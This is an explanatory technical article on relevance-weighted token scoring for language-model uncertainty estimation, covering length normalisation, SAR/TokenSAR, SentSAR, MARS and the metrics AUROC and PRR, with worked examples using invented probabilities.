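# Relevance-weighted token scoring for language model uncertainty

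## From token probabilities to one score, and the case for unequal weights

Relevance-weighted token scoring estimates how far to trust a language model's answer. A language model writes text piece by piece and computes a probability for each piece. Uncertainty estimation uses these probabilities to flag the most doubtful answers, so that a system can withhold them or pass them to a person. The simplest methods weight every piece equally, so an improbable "of" counts against an answer as much as an improbable name. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several methods, including SAR, MARS, CSL and LARS, that give more weight to the pieces that matter most to the answer.

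### Tokens, sequences and length

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To write an answer, the model reads the question, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. Each probability is therefore conditional on everything to its left. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole answer is the product

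$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $s$ the answer, $s_l$ its $l$-th token, $s_{<l}$ the tokens before that one, and $L$ the number of tokens. This is the sequence probability. It is the model's chance of writing exactly this string, which is a different thing from the chance that the string is true.

Its best-known defect is length. Every factor is at most 1, so the product can only shrink as the answer grows. Ten tokens at 0.9 apiece give 0.35 and thirty give 0.04, though no single step was any less certain. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, met the problem in machine translation and speech recognition, and divided the log-probability of each output by its number of tokens. Written as a product, the result is

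$$\tilde P(s\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)^{1/L}$$

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or the length-normalised score. Readers may know it in another guise. Perplexity, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out, measures the same quantity on an exponential scale. It is the reciprocal of the length-normalised score, and the two rank answers identically.

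Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, remark that the length correction has "little theoretical justification" despite its empirical success. On their reading, dividing by length assumes that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. That is sometimes roughly right, but less so on a dataset such as TriviaQA, where trivia questions have very short reference answers. A long reply there may well indicate uncertainty, and dividing by length removes that information from the score.

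Length normalisation also makes the score depend on how the vocabulary splits words. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Shakespeare" in two tokens, "Shake" and "-speare". The second token is almost certain after the first, so its probability is uninformative. If "Shake" has probability 0.40 and "-speare" 0.99, the length-normalised score is 0.63. If the vocabulary held the whole name as one token with the same overall probability, the score would be about 0.40, even though the model is equally uncertain about the author in both cases.

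### A weight for every token

Both formulas above are special cases of a more general one, in which each token has its own exponent:

$$\bar P_w(s\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)^{w_l},\qquad \log\bar P_w(s\mid x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l\,\log P(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)$$

A scoring function is any rule that turns the token probabilities of an answer into one number. In the formula, $w_l$ is the relevance weight of token $l$. The formula gives the sequence probability when every $w_l$ is 1 and the length-normalised score when every $w_l$ is $1/L$. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024) use this form in *Do Not Design, Learn* to cover both MARS and TokenSAR, the token-level part of SAR. Most of the other methods fit it or come close, and they differ in where the weights come from.

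A token's weight is the exponent on its probability, so a weight near zero brings that factor close to 1 and the token barely affects the score. An "of" with probability 0.10 multiplies the score by 0.56 when its weight is 0.25, and by 0.79 when its weight is 0.1. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the score is a weighted geometric mean and lies between the lowest and highest token probabilities in the answer.

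An example shows what the weights can do. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, take the question "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?" and the answer "density of an object", in which "density" does nearly all the work. Suppose, with invented probabilities and one token per word, that a model gives this answer. Suppose further that the same model, on a second wording of the question, answers "pressure of an object". (The second wording matters: one prompt could not give "density" 0.90 and "pressure" 0.30 as first words, since the two add up to more than 1.)

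| Answer | First word | of | an | object | Equal weights | Weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| density of an object (right) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.476 | about 0.70 |
| pressure of an object (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.673 | about 0.41 |

With equal weights, the wrong answer appears less uncertain than the right one, mainly because of the token "of", which supplies 78% of the right answer's total negative log-probability, against 4% for "density". That token's low probability need not reflect any doubt about physics. After "density", the model could just as well have stopped or continued with a comma or a verb, and any probability assigned to those options leaves less for "of". Giving the first word a weight of 0.7 reverses the order, but any weight above about 0.43 is enough if the other three tokens share the rest equally.

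Whoever chose those weights already knew which word held the answer, but a usable method has to identify that word in answers nobody has checked. The example also doesn't show how often real answers look like this, though there is some evidence on that. Duan and colleagues had OPT-13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters, write ten answers to each question in CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about short passages. For every token, they measured how much deleting it changed the answer's meaning and what share of the answer's total uncertainty it contributed. Most tokens mattered little to the meaning, but together these tokens contributed most of the uncertainty.

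Duan and colleagues summed the uncertainty over all tokens of similar relevance instead of averaging it, because irrelevant tokens are so numerous that an average would hide their combined effect. Summing is reasonable because a plain score is itself a sum over tokens. But it means that irrelevant tokens dominate partly by their number, and the experiment does not establish that the typical "of" is less certain than the typical noun. It also does not establish that the uncertainty on irrelevant tokens is useless for spotting errors, which only a test against correct and incorrect answers can do.

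### When the small word matters

The premise is a hypothesis, and it is easy to construct cases against it. Suppose a model answers a question about a mushroom with "It is not toxic", and the four words have probabilities 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90. The only serious doubt is about "not". The length-normalised score is 0.755. A scheme that gives "toxic" a weight of 0.7, because it is the only content word, and each other word 0.1 raises the score to 0.839. The answer then looks safer because its one important doubt has little weight. Negation causes similar trouble for metrics that count overlapping words. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) observe in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that these metrics overrate an answer that differs from the reference only by a negation token.

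A method that measures relevance by deletion might well give "not" a large weight, since removing it reverses the meaning, but the English article is harder to handle. Suppose a model is asked for a composer's nationality and splits its probability between "an Austrian" and "a German". It writes "an" with probability 0.35 and then "Austrian" with probability 0.95. Nearly all the uncertainty about the answer falls on the article, because choosing "an" rules out "German". Yet deleting "an" barely changes the meaning, so a meaning-based weight would be small and the score would barely reflect that uncertainty. The same problem can arise with other words, because each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it, and an earlier token can determine which fact a later token expresses.

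Yaldiz and colleagues use the answer "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa with its lovely sight" to raise a different problem. The word "might" conveys uncertainty, yet both it and the name may have high probability. No choice of weights helps in that situation, because a weighted geometric mean cannot fall below its lowest token probability. If every token is probable, the score is high. A scoring function would have to use the words themselves as well as their probabilities. The phrase "with its lovely sight" is also difficult to weight, because it adds to the meaning of the answer but has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. For catching errors, a token's relevance to correctness matters, not its relevance to meaning.

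### Where the scoring function goes

Researchers test a scoring function as one component of a larger procedure for estimating uncertainty. Three such procedures recur. Below, $S(s\mid x)$ is the score that any scoring function, weighted or not, gives to answer $s$.

The method called Confidence requires the least compute because it needs only one answer. It takes the model's most likely answer, $s$, and uses $-S(s\mid x)$ as the uncertainty. Changing the scoring function affects Confidence most directly, because nothing else enters the result.

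Predictive entropy needs several. The model answers the same question $B$ times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the uncertainty is the average negative log-score of the samples:

$$\mathcal H(x)\approx-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ln S(s_b\mid x)$$

Malinin and Gales used an ensemble of separately trained models. Kuhn and colleagues use a single model because training several large ones is often too expensive, and most later work on language models does the same. The quantity describes the question more than any one answer, since a high value means that the model tends to produce improbable answers to it.

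Predictive entropy has a blind spot of its own, which semantic entropy addresses. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with the capital of France. If a model's possible answers are "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy of the distribution is 0.94. Replace "Rome" with "It's Paris" and the entropy is still 0.94, though the model now puts 0.9 on one and the same city. Group the answers by meaning, add up the probabilities within each group, and the entropy falls to 0.33. In practice the procedure has only samples to work with, and the estimate is

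$$SE(x)\approx-\frac1{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\ln\sum_{s\in c_i}S(s\mid x)$$

where $C$ is the set of groups and $c_i$ one of them. Two answers belong to the same group if a second, smaller model judges that each follows from the other in the context of the question. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 pairs of answers by hand, that judgement was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Those are short answers. On 120 questions with answers of more than 20 tokens on average, Duan and colleagues found about 36.7% of the judgements undesirable. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, later applied the idea to confabulations, their term for answers that are both arbitrary and incorrect.

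Grouping answers by meaning partly does what relevance weights are meant to do. Answers that differ only in unimportant tokens go in one group, and Kuhn and colleagues expected this to reduce the effect of those tokens, though they did not test it. They also conceded that semantic entropy would still give too much weight to the probabilities of words other than keywords. For example, the "of" in "density of an object" still lowers that answer's contribution to its group. But because grouping leaves less for relevance weights to correct, they will probably improve semantic entropy less than they improve Confidence.

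### Measuring how well a score ranks answers

Researchers test these scores by running a model on questions with known answers and using a correctness judge, such as a word-overlap metric or another language model, to label each reply right or wrong. A good score assigns more uncertainty to the wrong replies than to the right ones.

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5,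 so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. The paper also shows that using a different correctness judge can change which method performs best.

PRR, the prediction rejection ratio, asks what the score would be worth to someone who discards doubtful answers. Throw out the least certain of the five, then the next, and record the accuracy of what remains:

| Answers kept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Average |
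|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This score | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Ideal order | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Random order, on average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The averages stand in for the areas under the three curves, and PRR is the share of the possible gain that the score achieves:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{random}}}=\frac{0.803-0.600}{0.870-0.600}\approx0.75$$

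A PRR of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is ideal. PRR is negative if the uncertainty score causes good answers to be discarded first. It can use a graded measure of quality instead of a right-or-wrong label, which is useful for translations and summaries, where any cut-off between good and bad is somewhat arbitrary.

By this measure, length normalisation, though popular, does not always outperform the plain sequence probability. Vashurin and colleagues pooled results from question answering, translation and summarisation for two models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and sorted them by output length. For outputs of 7 to 24 characters, perplexity reached a PRR of 0.71 and the plain sequence probability 0.67. For outputs of 86 to 138 characters, perplexity reached 0.41 and the sequence probability 0.54. Long and short outputs tend to come from different tasks, so length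 may not fully explain this reversal. Still, a relevance-weighted score that beats the length-normalised score may not beat the plain sequence probability.

AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring all five scores in the example gives 0.81, 0.49 and 0.16 for the right answers and 0.25 and 0.04 for the wrong ones, but leaves both measures unchanged. For the same reason, neither measure shows whether a score is calibrated, that is, whether about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. There is no reason to expect a weighted product to be calibrated. The 0.476 for "density of an object" is a geometric mean of word probabilities, and it does not mean that the answer has a 48% chance of being right. Length-normalised scores do not form a probability distribution over answers, because the scores of "Paris" and "It's Paris" can add up to more than 1.

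Calibration is a separate step that requires answers of known quality. Vashurin and colleagues compare two methods. The first sorts answers into bins by uncertainty and reports the average quality in each bin, which can change the original order. Their preferred method fits a curve that never rises as uncertainty grows, which preserves the order and gives users a number that reflects expected quality. Such a curve cannot repair a bad ranking. If the scoring function ranks "pressure of an object" above "density of an object", order-preserving calibration will keep that order, and only a different scoring function can reverse it.

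## TokenSAR and SAR: weights from deleting one token at a time

A scoring function needs some way of finding the word that holds the answer in order to rank "density of an object" above "pressure of an object". Duan and colleagues look for that word by removing the tokens of an answer one at a time and measuring how much each removal changes the meaning. Their method, Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), has two parts. TokenSAR weights the tokens inside one answer, while SentSAR compares several whole answers with each other and has no token weights. "Attention" has its everyday meaning here, since neither part uses the language model's attention values.

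### From deletion to weight

The language model first writes its answer in full, and the token probabilities come from that pass. Deletion happens afterwards and leaves them as they are. For each token, a second, much smaller model compares two texts: the question followed by the whole answer, and the question followed by the answer without that token. Duan and colleagues use a version of RoBERTa-large that reads both texts together and returns their similarity as a number between 0 and 1. One minus the similarity is the token's relevance:

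$$R_l = 1-g\big(x\cup s,\; x\cup s_{\setminus l}\big)$$

Here $g$ is the similarity model, $x$ the question, $s$ the answer and $s_{\setminus l}$ the answer without its $l$-th token. Dividing by the total gives relevance weights that add up to 1, and TokenSAR is the weighted sum of the negative log-probabilities:

$$w_l=\frac{R_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L}R_m},\qquad \text{TokenSAR}(s,x)=-\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l\log P(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)$$

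With invented similarities, "density of an object" works out as follows.

| | density | of | an | object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity after deletion | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Relevance | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Relevance weight | 0.761 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.174 |
| Negative log-probability | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.511 | 0.051 |
| Weighted contribution | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.009 |

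The contributions add up to 0.200, giving a weighted geometric mean of 0.82, compared with 0.476 under equal weights. The same weights give "pressure of an object" 0.39, so the right answer now ranks higher. The "of" has a weight of only 4% but still contributes half of the right answer's uncertainty, because its probability of 0.10 is much lower than those of the other tokens.

Duan and colleagues say that dividing by the total makes the tokens of one answer comparable and, like length normalisation, removes the bias against long answers. TokenSAR is the length-normalised score with uneven weights. If every deletion changed the meaning equally, each weight would be $1/L$ and the two scores would be equal. Comparing them therefore shows what the relevance weights contribute, while comparing TokenSAR with the plain sequence probability mixes that contribution with the effect of normalising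 for length.

### The averages behind the motivating study

In the study of OPT-13b's ten answers to each CoQA question, irrelevant tokens dominated the total uncertainty partly because there were so many of them. In the 2023 text of the paper, Duan and colleagues sorted the tokens into ten relevance bins of equal width and also computed the average share of uncertainty per token in each bin, which gives a rough check on how much each token contributes. On average, highly relevant tokens were slightly more uncertain than the rest. The "of" example shows the opposite pattern, since the function word is by far the least certain token. Such cases must exist, but they are not the main source of the total uncertainty.

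Duan and colleagues ran the same analysis on whole answers. They counted an answer as relevant if it resembled the other nine, with more probable answers counting for more. Here irrelevant answers carried more uncertainty both in total and on average. This is somewhat expected, since an answer unlike all the others is usually one that the model was unlikely to write. Still, the premise for adjusting whole answers is better supported than the premise for adjusting tokens.

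### SentSAR and the temperature t

SentSAR lowers the uncertainty of an answer that resembles the other samples. It first adds up the probabilities of those samples, each multiplied by its similarity to the answer in question, and then adds the result to the answer's own probability:

$$R_S(s_j)=\sum_{k\neq j}g(s_j,s_k)\,P(s_k\mid x),\qquad E_S(s_j)=-\log\Big(P(s_j\mid x)+\frac1t R_S(s_j)\Big)$$

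The SentSAR score for the question is the average of $E_S$ over all sampled answers. Semantic entropy uses a similar idea, but it gives each answer the full probability of the other answers in its group and none of the probability of answers outside the group. SentSAR instead adds part of another answer's probability when the two are partly similar.

The constant $t$, which Duan and colleagues call a temperature, sets how much the other answers count. They set it to 0.001, which gives similarity-weighted probability from other answers a thousand times the weight of the answer's own probability. Suppose a model answers "Who painted Guernica?" three times, with the invented probabilities below, and that the similarity is 0.95 between the two Picasso answers and 0.2 between either of them and the third.

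| Answer | Own probability | Support from the others | Sum at t = 1 | Sum at t = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.550 | 250.3 |
| Pablo Picasso | 0.20 | 0.345 | 0.545 | 345.2 |
| Salvador Dalí | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 100.3 |

"Picasso" and "Salvador Dalí" are equally probable, so their scores differ only because of the support from the other answers. At $t=0.001$, that support makes up 99.9% of the sum for "Picasso". If the model had given "Picasso" a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.30, its sum would fall from 250.3 to 250.0, which changes the logarithm by about 0.001. An answer's probability then affects the scores almost entirely through the support it adds to other answers. The sums are far above 1, so they aren't probabilities, but the factor of a thousand mostly adds the same constant to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

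Such an extreme setting of $t$ makes little difference. For OPT-13b on CoQA, SAR has an AUROC of 0.753 at $t=0.001$, 0.752 at $t=1$ and 0.743 at $t=10$. SentSAR alone goes from 0.720 to 0.719 to 0.714. (The paper's caption attributes this second series to TokenSAR, but TokenSAR has no $t$, and the values at 0.001 match SentSAR's elsewhere in the paper.) This is probably because, with ten samples, each answer draws support from nine others, which tend to outweigh its own probability even at $t=1$.

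When Duan and colleagues write the sum out in full, they multiply each similarity by the probability of the answer being scored, $P(s_j\mid x)$, instead of the probability of the other answer, $P(s_k\mid x)$. Read literally, the answer's own probability then factors out of the whole expression and counts in full whatever the value of $t$. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts their definition of sentence relevance. The formulas here follow that definition.

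The complete SAR score combines the two parts by replacing every sequence probability in the SentSAR formula with $e^{-\text{TokenSAR}}$, the weighted geometric mean from the first part. Each answer then contributes support according to how probable its relevant tokens are.

### Where the gain comes from

In the 2023 text, Duan and colleagues' main results cover the open models OPT and LLaMA, in six sizes, on CoQA, TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The version they published in August 2024, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, adds results for Vicuna (13 and 33 billion parameters), WizardLM-13b and LLaMA-2-13b-chat, which are instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow requests. They tested each of these models on TriviaQA and SciQ, sampling five answers per question.

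In both sets, an answer counts as correct if its Rouge-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, exceeds 0.5. This test is applied to the model's most likely answer, while the uncertainty is computed from the sampled answers. The table gives average AUROC. A setting is one model on one dataset.

| Score | OPT and LLaMA, 14 settings | Instruction-tuned models, 8 settings |
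|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, not normalised | 0.620 | 0.675 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalised | 0.681 | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.711 | 0.653 |
| TokenSAR | 0.691 | 0.678 |
| SentSAR | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| SAR | 0.722 | 0.724 |

For instruction-tuned models, Duan and colleagues highlight SAR's lead of 0.071 over semantic entropy. Little of this lead can be credited to relevance weights. Semantic entropy is a weak baseline on these models, since plain predictive entropy beats it by 0.022. SentSAR, which has no token weights, is the best of the six on average, and adding the weights to it lowers the average by 0.003.

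TokenSAR looks better when compared with length-normalised entropy, which it beats on the instruction-tuned models by 0.034 on average and in seven of the eight settings. Both normalise for length, so the uneven weights must account for the difference. But length normalisation itself lowers performance by 0.031 here, and the relevance weights do little more than recover that loss. TokenSAR beats plain predictive entropy, which is not length-normalised, by only 0.003 on average. It is ahead in five settings, level in two and behind in one. The averages come without error bars, and the ranking could easily change with another sample of questions.

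For OPT and LLaMA, by contrast, length normalisation helps a great deal, and TokenSAR improves AUROC by another 0.010 on average. More than half of that gain comes from one setting, OPT-2.7b on SciQ, where AUROC rises from 0.635 to 0.711. On CoQA, the dataset of the motivating study, TokenSAR and length-normalised entropy are within 0.004 of each other for all six models, and TokenSAR is behind for both LLaMA models. So although Duan and colleagues found many irrelevant tokens in CoQA answers, giving those tokens less weight produced no visible gain. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) also found later, in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, that TokenSAR does not always beat the better of the two plain scores.

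TokenSAR and SentSAR seem to work together for OPT-30b on CoQA, where each reaches 0.723 alone and SAR, which combines them, reaches 0.748. This supports Duan and colleagues' claim that the two are compatible, but it doesn't show that relevance weights produce the extra 0.025. SAR replaces SentSAR's unnormalised sequence probabilities with TokenSAR's weighted geometric means, which introduces relevance weights and length normalisation at the same time. For this model and dataset, length normalisation raises predictive entropy's score from 0.696 to 0.719, and relevance weights add another 0.004. Length normalisation may also account for most of SAR's gain over SentSAR. Testing SentSAR with ordinary length-normalised scores would settle this, but Duan and colleagues don't report that experiment.

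Whether the combination helps depends heavily on the dataset. On CoQA, SAR beats SentSAR for all six models, by 0.017 to 0.039. On SciQ, SAR does worse than SentSAR in all ten settings across both groups of models, and the loss for LLaMA-13b is 0.076. Results on TriviaQA are mixed. Length normalisation cannot fully explain the SciQ losses, because it improves plain predictive entropy there for every OPT and LLaMA model. Perhaps SentSAR benefits on those questions from information in the sequence probability that any normalised score discards, but the published figures are not enough to identify the cause.

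The results also depend on how answers are judged correct. The 2023 text repeats the OPT and LLaMA tests with a sentence-similarity model in place of Rouge-L. The answers and uncertainty scores stay the same, so only the correctness labels differ. On CoQA, SAR was the best method for all six models under Rouge-L. With the similarity model, plain predictive entropy (0.667 to 0.700) beats both TokenSAR (0.615 to 0.640) and SAR (0.629 to 0.654) for every model, and only SentSAR scores higher.

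### Other similarity models, and medical questions

Because all of SAR depends on the similarity model, Duan and colleagues tried three replacements for RoBERTa-large on CoQA. Two of them, MiniLM and MPNet, are general-purpose sentence models. The third, OPT-13b, is one of the language models under test, so users would not need a separate similarity model.

| Model answering | Semantic entropy | SAR with RoBERTa-large | SAR with MiniLM | SAR with MPNet | SAR with OPT-13b |
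|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7b | 0.699 | 0.735 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.716 |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.739 | 0.731 |
| OPT-13b | 0.725 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.740 | 0.733 |
| OPT-30b | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.738 | 0.739 | 0.734 |

SAR still outperforms semantic entropy when a different model compares the sentences. Its performance drops by about 0.01 with MiniLM or MPNet and by up to 0.02 with OPT-13b. Duan and colleagues attribute the larger drop with OPT-13b to the fact that it wasn't designed to compare sentences.

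The test gives only limited evidence about relevance weights because SAR uses similarity twice, once to compare an answer with its shortened copies and once to compare different answers. A model could be good at comparing sampled answers, which may name different people, but poor at comparing an answer with a copy that differs by a single token. Replacing the similarity model in TokenSAR alone would have tested the relevance judgement directly.

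The medical results have the same limitation, since Duan and colleagues report SAR only in its complete form. They used MedQA, drawn from professional board examinations, and MedMCQA, drawn from entrance examinations. For Vicuna-13b, SAR and semantic entropy are practically equal on MedQA (0.598 and 0.599), but SAR scores higher on MedMCQA (0.717 against 0.685). For LLaMA-2-13b-chat, SAR scores higher on both MedQA (0.616 against 0.609) and MedMCQA (0.702 against 0.655). For WizardLM-13b, they report only MedQA, where SAR again scores higher (0.635 against 0.620).

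SAR is therefore ahead in four of five settings, but these figures don't isolate the contribution of the token weights. The comparison also omits unnormalised predictive entropy, which was the stronger baseline for the same models on trivia and science. Scores on MedQA are low in absolute terms, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### How well deletion finds the relevant token

A similarity model can usually process text with a whole word removed, but often not text with a token removed, because many tokens are only parts of words. Lin and colleagues object that deleting these pieces produces non-words and badly broken sentences, which could confuse the model.

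If the answer "Shakespeare" is split into the tokens "Shake" and "-speare", deleting either token leaves only the other. If both deletions damage the meaning equally, each token gets a weight of one half, and TokenSAR equals the length-normalised score. In a longer answer, the name would have two large relevance values where a one-token name has one, and half of its weight would go to "-speare", which is almost certain after "Shake". The way a name is split would therefore affect how much it counts. It is hard to predict whether the similarity model treats both pieces as equally important, and Duan and colleagues do not examine split words separately.

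Deleting one token at a time also gives too little weight to repeated information. Suppose a model answers a question about a date with "She won it in 1903, so the year is 1903". Removing either "1903" barely changes the meaning because the other remains. Both therefore get low relevance, although together they are the entire answer. A better similarity model would not fix this, because the procedure never removes both at once.

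The formula that Duan and colleagues give includes the question in both of the texts it compares, although Lin and colleagues describe the comparison as between only the answer and its shortened copy, and call the weights unaware of context. Including the question should lower the weight of words that merely repeat it. If the question already names Marie Curie, for example, deleting "Curie" from the answer removes little information from the combined text. But the similarity model has no instruction to find the part that answers the question. An unrequested detail, such as the city where the ceremony took place, adds new meaning and can get a large weight even when the user asked only for the year, so the objection is right about such details, though too strong as stated.

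TokenSAR runs the similarity model once for each token, so an answer of $L$ tokens needs $L$ comparisons. SentSAR needs one for each pair of answers. For five sampled answers of 20 tokens each, TokenSAR makes 100 comparisons and SentSAR makes ten, although many of them can run in parallel. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity calculations may slow the method down in practice. They report timings only for SentSAR, using Vicuna-13b on SciQ. With five samples, SentSAR takes 7.86 seconds per question, including 2.58 for similarity, compared with 5.28 for predictive entropy and 6.78 for semantic entropy. With two samples, it takes 2.64 seconds. These timings leave out the deletion step, so they don't show how long TokenSAR or complete SAR would take.

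Besides requiring more comparisons, long answers make the weights more uniform. Deleting the key word from a four-word answer can destroy its meaning, but no single deletion changes an answer of several paragraphs much, so every similarity is close to 1. Dividing by the total would preserve the proportions between tokens if all the drops in similarity shrank by the same factor as answers got longer. But a similarity model rarely returns exactly 1 for two texts that differ, even when the missing word is "the", so part of each drop can remain however long the answer is. Suppose that every deletion lowers the similarity by 0.01 for this reason, and that deleting a key word lowers it by a further $2.8/L$. The key word's relevance is then 71 times that of a function word in an answer of 4 tokens, 8 times in an answer of 40, and only 1.7 times in an answer of 400. As the ratio approaches 1, the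 weights approach $1/L$ and TokenSAR approaches the length-normalised score.

This argument is based on the formula and invented numbers, and Duan and colleagues did not measure how their weights change with length. They found that, compared with length-normalised entropy, SAR changes the ranks of medium and long answers most. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument, because SentSAR shows the same pattern without any token weights, so the weights may not be the cause.

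## MARS: weights from masking phrases and re-judging the answer

Like TokenSAR, MARS (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring) removes part of an answer and weights that part by how much meaning the answer loses without it. Bakman and colleagues presented it in August 2024 at the same conference as the published version of SAR. MARS removes whole phrases instead of single tokens, and it replaces the general similarity model with one trained to decide whether one answer to a question can stand in for another. These changes address two weaknesses of TokenSAR, which cuts words into pieces and can give a large weight to details nobody asked for.

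### Can the shortened answer replace the full one?

A small grammar model called Flair splits the answer into phrases. For example, it divides "The happy man has been eating at the dinner" into "The happy man", "has been eating", "at" and "the dinner". MARS then masks one phrase at a time by leaving it out, and gives a second model the question, the full answer and the shortened answer.

The second model is BERT matching, or BEM, which Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) built to grade question-answering systems in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. BEM normally compares a system's answer with a reference answer and returns the probability that the system's answer is an acceptable substitute. MARS uses the language model's own full answer as the reference. The comparison therefore doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, and even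 a completely wrong answer can have one phrase that clearly matters most.

BEM suits this purpose better than a similarity model because of how Bulian and colleagues define equivalence. One answer can replace another if it keeps all the information relevant to the question and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous, so it can omit irrelevant details. If a user asks only for the year of a prize, removing the city of the ceremony should leave BEM's output high and the city's weight low. Equivalence also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" when the question asks which teachers are retiring, because the question already supplies the word "teachers".

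To train BEM, Bulian and colleagues collected human ratings of answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and fine-tuned a 110-million-parameter BERT model on 9,090 of these ratings. On held-out examples, BEM matched the human ratings 89.7% of the time, while F1, the usual measure of word overlap, matched them 76% of the time, or 83% with a tuned threshold. Bulian and colleagues also checked 300 predictions on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and agreed with BEM on 87% of them.

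MARS uses BEM on text rather different from its training data. BEM was trained on short, complete answers copied from a passage, and Bulian and colleagues warn that their approach does not directly apply to long answers. MARS also produces fragments such as "is the capital city of Japan", and Bakman and colleagues do not report how accurate BEM is on these.

### From BEM's output to a weight

Suppose the answer has $L$ tokens, and let $o_k$ be BEM's output when phrase $h_k$ is missing. The importance of the phrase is $1-o_k$, and its $|h_k|$ tokens share this equally. A softmax then turns the shares into importance coefficients $u_l$ that add up to 1, and the final relevance weight is halfway between that coefficient and the uniform weight:

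$$a_l=\frac{1-o_k}{|h_k|}\ \text{ for each token } l \text{ in } h_k,\qquad u_l=\frac{e^{a_l/0.01}}{\sum_{m=1}^{L}e^{a_m/0.01}},\qquad w_l=\frac{1}{2L}+\frac{u_l}{2}$$

The 0.01 is the softmax temperature, which is separate from the temperature used for sampling answers and from SentSAR's $t$. The following example applies the calculation to "density of an object", using invented BEM outputs.

| | density | of | an | object |
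|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM output without the phrase | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Importance of the phrase | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of each token | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After the softmax | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Relevance weight | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With the earlier token probabilities and the same weights, the right answer scores 0.65 and "pressure of an object" scores 0.45. The order is correct, but the word "of" still accounts for 68% of the right answer's uncertainty.

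That is a consequence of the last step. However unimportant a token is, its weight cannot fall below $1/(2L)$, half of what length normalisation would give it. Taking logarithms makes the compromise plain:

$$\log \text{MARS}=\tfrac12\cdot\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)+\tfrac12\sum_{l=1}^{L}u_l\log P(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)$$

The first half is the logarithm of the ordinary length-normalised score, and only the second half depends on relevance. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses MARS as a baseline and describes it in much the same way. Bakman and colleagues say the mixture lets the score reflect both length and meaning.

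The softmax, by contrast, magnifies small differences. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.05 between two tokens' shares becomes a ratio of $e^{5}$, or about 148, between their coefficients. A difference of 0.10 becomes a ratio of about 22,000. The coefficients therefore show which phrase ranked first but very little about how large the difference was. This works well when one phrase holds the answer. But when a question asks for two things, such as a name and a year, and BEM's outputs rank one as slightly more important, the other can get no more weight than filler. BEM's 90% accuracy is for yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't establish that a gap of 0.05 between two of its outputs is meaningful.

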